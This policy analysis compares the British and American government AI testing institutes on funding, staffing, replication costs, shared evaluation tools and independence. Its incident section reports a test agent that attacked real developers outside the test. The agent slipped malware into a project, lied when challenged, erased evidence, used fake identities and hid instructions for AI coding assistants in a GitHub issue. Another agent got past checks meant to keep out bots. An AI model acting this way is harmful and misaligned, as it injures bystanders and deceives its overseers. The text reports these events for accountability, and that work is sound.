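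The two outlets also seem to have used British funding figures for different years. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, the earlier £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million. The £60 million for 2026/27 is about $80 million, which is eight times CAISI's regular funding of $10 million, or a little over five times the $15 million it has with the loan. The eightfold ratio is the better guide to the long term, because the loan covers only two years.

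Neither ratio measures spending on tests. UK AISI also pays for outside research, and CAISI has to write guidance and track foreign competitors.

Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House spending ceiling allowed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought that amount would let CAISI do much the same work "a little bit better". A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, which is more than UK AISI receives.

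### Staff and specialist knowledge

CAISI does not appear to publish a headcount, so the threefold difference in staff is Transformer's unofficial figure. The $15 million budget gives a rough upper limit on staff. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, it pays for 60 people and leaves nothing for computing. UK AISI had already recruited more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), whereas its parent department had employed one AI researcher a year earlier.

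CAISI's small team has a strong reputation. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. But the Associated Press reported that CAISI had lost staff, and on a small team a few departures could remove everyone who knows how to run a particular test.

Both institutes can borrow specialists. The UK government says that its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and defence science agencies work closely with UK AISI. CAISI can call on experts across the American government and test models in classified settings. It can therefore do more in fields such as hacking and weapons than its own budget would pay for, provided other agencies lend their people when a developer delivers a model.

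Published results favour UK AISI over CAISI. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This fits the difference in resources, but CAISI may have reported vulnerabilities privately. The number of tests is a less informative comparison because UK AISI reports how many models it has tested (more than 30 by December 2025), while CAISI's published total counts evaluations.

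### Computing power

Neither institute seems to publish how much computing power it has. The *Fourth progress report* mentions a £1.5 billion British investment in AI computing, but that money was for government and academia in general.

For most tests of closed models, the developer or a cloud company runs the model on its own computers. The institute needs a token allowance and some ordinary servers for the scaffold. Open-weight models require more equipment. The weights of DeepSeek's V4 Pro take up about 865 gigabytes, which would fit on a server with eight AI chips of 141 gigabytes each. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour, the server would cost about $770 a day, which even CAISI could afford for weeks at a time.

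Testing costs more when agents work for longer. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests could lead people to underestimate hacking risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute with a small token budget could therefore confirm a developer's reassuring score only because neither had paid to run the agent for long enough.

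### What does a replication cost?

The costs below are rough estimates, because neither institute publishes its own. They are based on published run counts and token limits, with assumed prices of $25 per million output tokens and $5,000 for a week of a researcher's time.

Rerunning GPQA-Diamond would cost about $100 if the model writes 20,000 tokens for each of the 198 questions, at $25 per million output tokens. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and CAISI allows up to 500,000 weighted tokens for each, or 250 million in total. The weighting discounts input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens, so pricing the total at the output rate gives a reasonable upper estimate of $6,250. Two researchers working for a week to match the developer's settings and read transcripts would add $10,000.

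The whole rerun would cost about $16,000, or roughly a thousandth of CAISI's yearly funding. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, lack of money cannot explain why CAISI has published no deliberate rerun of an American developer's benchmark. CAISI would also need the developer's exact settings, a few weeks of staff time and permission to publish the result.

A long hacking test costs far more to build than to run. Suppose each of 12 attempts on a cyber range uses 100 million tokens. Most of these would be text the model rereads, which is billed at a discount, so the average price might be $1 to $5 per million tokens. The 12 attempts would then cost between $1,200 and $6,000. UK AISI and SpecterOps took five months to build the Zero Energy range. If four people worked on it full time, their labour cost about $420,000.

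UK AISI can reuse the range, but perhaps not for long. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it on every attempt, so a later model could improve on that result only by finishing faster.

Time is also a serious constraint. Twelve attempts run one after another would take nearly eight days at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace and three weeks at GPT-6 Astra's. Running them in parallel is faster but leaves testers little chance to improve the scaffold between attempts.

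A human trial needs paid participants and graders. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and internet-only groups involved 28 people with up to 16 hours each. At $150 an hour, their time would cost about $67,000. If graders spent six hours on each protocol at the same rate, that would add $25,000. Two researchers to handle recruitment, instructions and analysis for three months would bring the total to about $220,000. More money would help only a little, because recruiting suitable biologists could easily take longer than the developer is willing to delay its launch.

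Large red-teaming exercises need the most labour unless software writes the attacks. According to the business magazine Raconteur, UK AISI evaluations of 22 models involved 1.8 million attacks, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a success rate of about 3.4 per cent. At 5,000 tokens per attack and an average of $5 per million tokens, the models' answers would cost $45,000. If people spent one minute on each attack, the work would take 30,000 hours, or about 18 working years, and cost $1.5 million at $50 an hour.

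| Exercise | Estimated cost of running the models | Estimated cost of people | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of SWE-bench Verified | up to $6,250 | $10,000 | Staff time |
| Long hacking test, 12 attempts | $1,200 to $6,000 | $420,000 to build the range | Time before release, and people who can build ranges |
| Trial with 28 biologists | small | $220,000 | Specialists and time |
| Red-teaming with 1.8 million attempts | $45,000 | $1.5 million | People |

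All four exercises together would cost about $2.2 million. If CAISI spent its entire $15 million on them, it could complete the full set six times in a year, and UK AISI could complete it about 36 times with $80 million. Both institutes have many other duties, so they could spend only part of their budgets this way, but a repeat set would cost less whenever they could reuse a range. CAISI could check benchmark scores for every major model, but it would have to choose a few models for the expensive exercises.

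Some tests also depend on secure facilities, which a larger token budget cannot replace. Testing an agent with its protections off requires a network it cannot use to harm outsiders, and questions about weapons may require classified computers.

### Inspect and other shared tools

Much of the work behind an evaluation is the same for every model. UK AISI said its first test suites had taken "thousands of hours" to build. An institute that reuses another's software avoids part of that work.

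UK AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, in spring 2024, free for anyone to use. Inspect handles prompts, tools, multi-turn conversations, and grading by another language model, so a tester can run the same test on a new model without rewriting the surrounding code. CAISI used a standard Inspect agent when it ran SWE-bench Verified on V4 Pro and other models.

UK AISI has since released tools for other parts of the job, according to the list of posts on its website. Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests, the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit helps testers isolate agents, and Inspect Scout searches transcripts. Transect, announced in autumn 2026, helps testers follow an agent's work and check interpretations of it against the transcript. These tools save the most staff time on long agentic tests, which can produce more text than anyone could read.

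Using the same software also makes a replication easier to describe. If the developer uses Inspect too, it can send the institute its settings file and a log of every answer. The institute can then check whether a difference between their scores came from the prompt, the token limit or the grader.

But shared software can spread the same error to every institute that uses it. In the 2024 joint exercise, Singapore's score on a mathematics benchmark was about six points too low, partly because of differences in the software that extracted answers. The teams noticed because the other two institutes had different scores. If all three had used the same faulty code, they would probably have got the same wrong score.

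Open-source code reduces this risk because anyone can inspect it and report faults. An institute can also run part of the test through separately written software, or spend a few hours marking a sample of answers by hand.

### The August 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes what the institute's agents had done in the three days before the detection.

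The institute had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, all within 10 of those runs.

These totals are a poor basis for comparing the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that the two may not have faced the same conditions. Counting runs instead of actions gives 9 of 43 for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for Sol, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left account details and instructions in public and later agents found and used them.

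Most of the actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent, which spent 34 hours on the attack. Its task was to break into the simulated network, and it searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found one developer's real software project, whose name resembled a word used in the range, and then a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's network records. Neither developer was connected to the test. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine in the range would install an update of one developer's software, so it tried to put malware into that software.

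The agent combined the malware with a working bug fix. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the project history to hide the evidence and used a second account to vouch for the change. It also hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a GitHub issue and, under false identities, sent the developers five file transfers, two of which carried malware. The project's maintainer rejected the change.

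Sol's actions all came from one run. Sol opened accounts with six internet services and got past four tests meant to keep out automated users, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). It then put a malicious server online, but on a network port that no ordinary system would contact.

UK AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, but it admitted that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped them.

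The agents used internet access that the institute had given them for downloading tools, and did not break out of their sandbox. The institute had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability, and had not told the agents to avoid contacting real people. Its monitoring covered the system in general and could not block an agent's actions as they happened.

In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. This may have made it more likely to look for a solution outside them, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

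### The pause and the repairs

Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and contacted the people affected. By the time of the *iTnews* article, staff had scanned around 40,000 transcripts from earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

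The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring of evaluations, and tests redesigned on the assumption that an agent might exceed its instructions. The redesign included checking that agents could solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made all three changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most evaluation work.

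The pause lasted about two months, but other testing continued. During the pause, the institute published its supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra, in which other language models simulated the internet. By 10 November it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy with OpenAI's usual protections off.

The new controls may affect later comparisons, because an agent that can no longer download tools freely might score lower than it would have in July. If a developer gives its agent open internet access and the institute does not, the resulting difference in scores could look like a failed replication. The institute therefore needs to publish its network settings with its scores.

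### What the incident says about UK AISI

The institute responded quickly to the alert, but by then it had missed up to three days of unsanctioned activity. It also had reason to expect trouble, because on 21 July, four days before the activity began, it had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

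For a replicator, the badly configured prompt is almost as worrying as the missing network controls. If a task appears impossible, an agent may give up or waste its tokens, and its low score is then a poor measure of its ability. If UK AISI had used that prompt to check a developer's claim, it could have reported a false discrepancy or wrongly confirmed that a model was harmless. The new checks on task design address this problem.

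A larger budget might not have prevented the incident. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have far more money, reported agents exceeding their limits in the same period. The faults at UK AISI were in its configuration and monitoring, and the institute fixed the most urgent ones in about two months.

The institute was unusually open about its failure. It named the models, gave the number of runs and explained its own mistakes. It also released a 35-page technical report, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In August it could not determine how far the agent had believed its targets were fictional, and it kept investigating. Researchers later gave Mythos 5 an edited summary of its work that made clear the target was a real person outside the test. The model attacked just as often, The Indian Express reported in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

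Outsiders still have to rely heavily on the institute's account of its own conduct. Anthropic did a separate analysis, but it concerned the model's alignment, and Anthropic has an interest in how people explain its model's behaviour. UK AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. A reviewer with the full logs could check whether the institute counted all the unsanctioned actions and whether its repairs would have stopped them.

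## How independent are they of developers and of their own governments?

An institute's verdict on a developer's claim is less credible if the developer or a politician could have changed it. CAISI is funded by the government, not by the companies it tests, but the White House asked one of its directors to resign within days of his starting work, according to Hindustan Times. UK AISI has had no such upheaval, but it runs a research fund to which OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

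The table divides independence into seven questions. "High" means neither a developer nor a politician seems able to decide the matter alone, "low" means one of them can, and "medium" means they have some influence.

| Question | UK AISI | Source | CAISI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | High: the institute | UK AISI's *Early lessons* | Medium: the centre, within the administration's priorities | NIST's announcement of May 2026 |
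| Who controls access to closed models? | Low: developers, and at times the US government | ITPro and Stan | Low: developers, under voluntary agreements | Transformer |
| Who pays? | Medium: the British government, with developers contributing to one research fund | UK government | High: Congress, plus a federal loan | Transformer |
| Where did staff work before? | Medium: some senior staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | AI Security Institute | Medium: the head of AI safety at OpenAI | Transformer |
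| Where do staff work afterwards? | Not known | — | Not known | — |
| Who approves publication? | Not known | The institute's 2024 policy does not specify | Low: White House officials can stop it | Hindustan Times |
| Who can dismiss the director? | Not known | — | Low: in practice, the White House | Hindustan Times |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a single weak point can be enough for a result to be suppressed. The scores also depend on what has become public. The evidence behind CAISI's two lowest scores on government control emerged only because officials fell out and talked to reporters. UK AISI has had no comparable public quarrel, perhaps because ministers interfere less, or perhaps because nobody has reported it.

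### Ties to the developers

Both institutes depend on developers for access to closed models, and UK AISI has further ties to most of the companies it tests. The broadest is with Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the company and the British government announced a partnership covering science, public services and security. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, the company gives UK AISI "priority technical access" to its leading models, and the two exchange more technical information.

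The memorandum is voluntary and runs for 36 months, according to Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation*. Google DeepMind may develop a version of Gemini for government use, aligned with the national curriculum. If the government hopes to use Gemini in schools, it has a reason to want favourable findings about its safety.

A separate agreement between the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind covers research. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and ideas, joint publications and joint work on monitoring a model's chain of thought. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that it will share its proprietary models for this research.

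Joint research with developers could lead an institute to check its own work. Suppose Google DeepMind claims that a monitor reading Gemini's reasoning catches 95 per cent of sabotage attempts, and that UK AISI helped to design the monitor. The institute's researchers would be especially well placed to test the claim, but they would share the embarrassment if the monitor failed. UK AISI could reduce this problem by giving the retest to staff who had not worked on the monitor and by disclosing the collaboration.

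Microsoft announced a testing agreement with UK AISI alongside its American one in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft also contributes to the Alignment Project, the research fund that OpenAI supports.

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million to fund outside researchers who study how to make AI systems act as intended. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when new money brought the total to £27 million, according to AISI. OpenAI's pledge is about a fifth of that total and nearly half of the £12 million added in February. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that also funds the project. A Google DeepMind scientist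 sits on the fund's seven-member advisory board.

This money threatens the institute's testing less than it may seem to, because it goes to some 60 outside projects rather than to the people who test models, and OpenAI's pledge is less than a tenth of UK AISI's annual budget. OpenAI's Mia Glaese said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

The danger would be greater if the institute depended on the companies renewing their pledges. The government said in February that a second round of grants would open in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, so the fund doesn't appear to be a regular source of income. Even with a single donation, though, an official who has asked OpenAI for money may find it harder to tell the company that its safeguards have failed.

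Staff also link the institutes to developers. UK AISI advertises that its more than 100 technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees may give their old company the benefit of the doubt, or judge it harshly if they left on bad terms. They may also own shares in it, but an institute can require them to sell. A tester's hope of a future job at one of the companies is harder to deal with. A compulsory waiting period before testers could join a developer would help but would also discourage applicants, because AI companies are among the main employers of people with these skills.

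### Does closeness lead to better tests?

Institutes have good reason to keep their ties to developers. Many of the people who know how to get the most out of a model or break its safeguards learned to do so at an AI company. Testers also need the deep access that companies give only to people they trust. In 2025, UK AISI used such access to OpenAI's systems to find weaknesses that someone with an ordinary account would probably have missed. An institute with no ties to developers might be impartial but know too little to notice a false claim.

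This argument works only if the institute publishes bad results too, and UK AISI has done so. In September 2026, seven months after OpenAI's pledge, it published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks. News of the White House's request to withhold new models had broken four days earlier, so UK AISI published an embarrassing result when it had a lot to lose. OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra in November. UK AISI had also reported the July attacks on real developers by Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, another of its funders.

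These cases show that a donation does not guarantee that UK AISI will stay silent. They are weaker evidence about results the institute has not published, or about its treatment of Google DeepMind, the company with the broadest partnership. The institute also does not always name the companies concerned. For example, its 2025 comparison of biological safeguards kept them anonymous.

CAISI has provided much less evidence of this kind. Its own recent reports criticise only Chinese models by name, and one of its verdicts on an American developer's safeguards became public through the developer. During the export-control dispute of June 2026, Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers had "tested both our prior and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*).

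The praise may have been deserved, but officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so readers could not check how long the testers had tried, which attacks came closest to succeeding, or whether "extraordinarily strong" was CAISI's phrase. If only the developer can discuss a test, the public will mostly hear about tests that went well.

OpenAI has also lobbied on CAISI's behalf. In June it called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and it discussed preserving the centre's power with administration officials. OpenAI may value competent testing. It may also prefer a civilian body it knows to security agencies that could delay its launches. AI analysts raised the possibility of such delays under the new executive order.

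### CAISI's leadership in 2026

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, started work as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April and was out of the job by Thursday. According to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, White House officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and some senior figures had not known in advance that he had been chosen. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic and had declared it a supply chain risk.

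A Commerce Department official gave a blander explanation, saying the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Neither account mentions any fault in his work.

Removing Burns, a former Anthropic employee, did not clearly make CAISI more independent of developers. He had already given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job, according to Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. CAISI also kept a former OpenAI researcher as its head of AI safety. If the White House removed him because it was feuding with Anthropic, Burns's successors had reason to worry about how it would react to a report that favoured the company.

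Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced him. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation became public only in October, through a report in The Information relayed by CNA. Cairncross may therefore have already been helping to manage CAISI when he and others told it in June to stop publishing its assessments.

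CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the June export controls, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision to impose them. Fall was involved mainly afterwards, and was behind the discussions with Anthropic's executives about restoring access, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, which cites Politico. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, and CAISI was not among the named participants, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

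Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, about three months after he started. The administration gave no reason. According to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), a Commerce official indicated that the appointment had always been interim. In April, however, the department had announced him as the centre's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, cites public reporting that the White House ousted both Fall and Burns, but the evidence is much stronger for Burns.

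NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. Almost 16 weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the post was still vacant.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press described informal reporting to a White House office, which is probably the same change. Both stories rely on unnamed officials, and neither mentions a public document that sets out who now approves CAISI's work.

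### Would White House control bring influence or interference?

Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The publication halt is evidence of muting, but the reported reason was national security, not industry interests.

Moving closer to the White House could also make the centre more useful. In June CAISI had tested at least one of the disputed Anthropic models, but it was too removed from the officials making the decision for its results to matter much. If its staff worked alongside those officials, a finding that a developer's safeguards had failed could affect whether the government objected to a launch. Supporters of the move also hope it will bring the centre more money.

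UK AISI has published unflattering results about leading models despite its closeness to the prime minister. It is part of the Cabinet Office, and Jade Leung, one of its leaders, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. One of its interim directors came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Whether officials can stop a report, and whether they have done so before, therefore seems to matter more than how close they are to the testers.

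The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest if the same officials manage the testers and decide whether the government objects to a model's release. Suppose the White House raises no objection to a model because its developer claims that it has no universal jailbreak, and CAISI finds one a month later. Publishing the result would embarrass the officials as well as the company. The officials could withhold it because they honestly but wrongly believed that the details were too sensitive to release.

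Testing could also decline without anyone suppressing a result. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios told a House hearing in January that the most important thing for CAISI was to focus on what NIST is "really good at", which he took to be standards. If he now directs some of its senior staff, they may spend more time on standards and less on testing models.

Senior officials also sometimes disagree, so it is unclear whose priorities would prevail. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although both had pushed to give security a larger role in model testing.

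### National interest and the reports on Chinese models

CAISI's recent public assessments criticise Chinese models, while most of its work on American ones stays private. CAISI is part of a government that has an interest in the comparison. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a list that would have required Americans to get a licence to use their software, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The NSA and Cairncross's office also considered an advisory on the threats from Chinese AI laboratories, which would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models. Officials who feared that such measures would stifle innovation prevailed, but a damaging CAISI report could strengthen the case for reviving them.

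CAISI's supporters in Congress value the reports partly for the same reason. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) calls the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models part of "our fight to maintain American leadership in AI".

None of this makes the published measurements wrong, because a government can choose its targets for political reasons and still test them properly. CAISI reproduced scores that DeepSeek and Z.ai had published, and it had little reason to report this if it only wanted to discredit the companies. Outsiders can also repeat the public benchmarks. The NDTV article criticizes CAISI for revealing little about how it evaluates models. That criticism is too harsh on the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, which gives settings, scores and a statistical method, but it is fair about the private PortBench.

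National interest could more easily affect choices that leave every individual score correct, such as which benchmarks to include and how to weight them. UK AISI's work provides a partial check on CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro trails by eight months overall. UK AISI estimated that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking alone. Hacking was one of V4 Pro's weaker subjects in CAISI's tests, so one might expect the gap there to be larger than eight months. But the two institutes used different tests, and the difference is too small to suggest serious bias.

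CAISI also reportedly dropped propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations, apparently leaving out some material that would have made Chinese models look worse. It would be unlikely to do this if its only aim were to attack Chinese AI.

The selective publication does more damage to comparisons between countries. Suppose CAISI checks ten safety claims by Chinese developers and ten by American ones, and three in each group are false. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers learn about three false Chinese claims and no false American ones. Every report is accurate, but readers may conclude that American developers are more honest.

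Britain depends on American companies for access to most of the models UK AISI tests, and it wants those companies to invest in the country and supply its public services. If these interests affected the institute's work, they would probably make it too lenient with American developers. CAISI is under pressure to be hard on Chinese developers and, at least while the White House wants American companies to succeed, easy on American ones. A joint report by the two institutes on a Chinese model doesn't remove the pressure to be easy on American developers, because neither institute is testing a company that its own government wants to please.

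### A legal basis for CAISI

No law sets out CAISI's present responsibilities, including its agreements with developers and its work on foreign models. The administration can therefore change CAISI's role without asking Congress, as it has already done with the name. Representative Jay Obernolte argued in January that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create its own agency, and Kratsios agreed that CAISI should have a basis in law.

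The AI Security and Innovation Act would provide one. The House Science Committee considered and amended the bill in the last week of June 2026, according to Transformer, and it had not become law by mid-July. The Associated Press' account of CAISI's position in November does not mention any new law. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

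The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, and greater stability might help it recruit. But a legal basis alone would not have kept Burns in his job or prevented the publication halt. Transformer's description of the bill mentions neither a protected term for the director nor a duty to publish. A requirement to publish each verdict within a fixed period would be more useful for checking developers' claims. Officials could withhold dangerous details, but would have to report to Congress each time they did.

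UK AISI also seems to lack some of these protections, because the government could move it to another department in July. Ministers could fill two of the gaps in the table without legislation by publishing the rules for dismissing its director and for approving its reports.

### A home outside the Commerce Department

Some lawmakers want to move CAISI because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a successful American product. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only require a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, to another Commerce office or a standalone agency within the department. The draft Great American AI Act would move it out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. According to Transformer, lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, War and State as alternatives, but these talks were preliminary in July.

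Each of these departments has relevant expertise and a conflict of interest. The Department of Energy has national security laboratories, but it already has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War uses AI models, but it quarrelled with Anthropic over their military use. The State Department could help with foreign agreements, but diplomacy would give it a reason to make reports on some countries milder and reports on others harsher.

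Moving CAISI to another department would also not address the main events of 2026. The reports attribute the removal of Burns and the publication halt to White House officials, who could give the same instructions to another department. CAISI might even publish less in a security department, because being a civilian agency was one reason it could share its findings publicly. An agency outside all the departments, with its own budget and a legal duty to publish, would address the problem more directly, but none of the proposals Transformer describes goes that far.

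### Licensed private auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would also have CAISI license and oversee independent private organisations that audit AI models. The leading developers would have to employ one of these auditors, but would not have to follow its recommendations. Developers are also becoming more interested in auditing. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has called for an industry-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American securities brokers.

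Private auditors could do much of the work that a small government centre cannot do. An auditor with permanent access to a company's models could rerun the company's benchmarks on the exact version it planned to release, and read the logs that government testers rarely see. Several competing auditors would also be harder for one White House official to silence than a single government office.

Auditors are less independent when the developer is their customer. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can already limit outside evaluators' access and stop using them. A developer that could choose its auditor might hire the most lenient one, and an auditor that depended on a single large client might hesitate to publish a finding that the client's claim had failed. Congress could have CAISI assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. CAISI could also recheck a random sample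 of each auditor's work and withdraw the licence of any that reported results dishonestly.

That would leave auditors dependent on CAISI, and a White House that controlled CAISI could threaten an auditor's licence for praising a company the White House disliked or criticising one it favoured. Private auditing would therefore not remove the need for an independent government body. The plan may also not become law. In mid-July its authors, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had not formally introduced the full bill and were trying to pass parts of it separately, while many Democrats objected to a provision overriding state AI laws. Transformer suggested that Congress might take up the auditing plan after the November elections. The newer American AI Security Act would instead put the NSA, which is part of the War Department and does much of its work in secret, in charge of compulsory testing.
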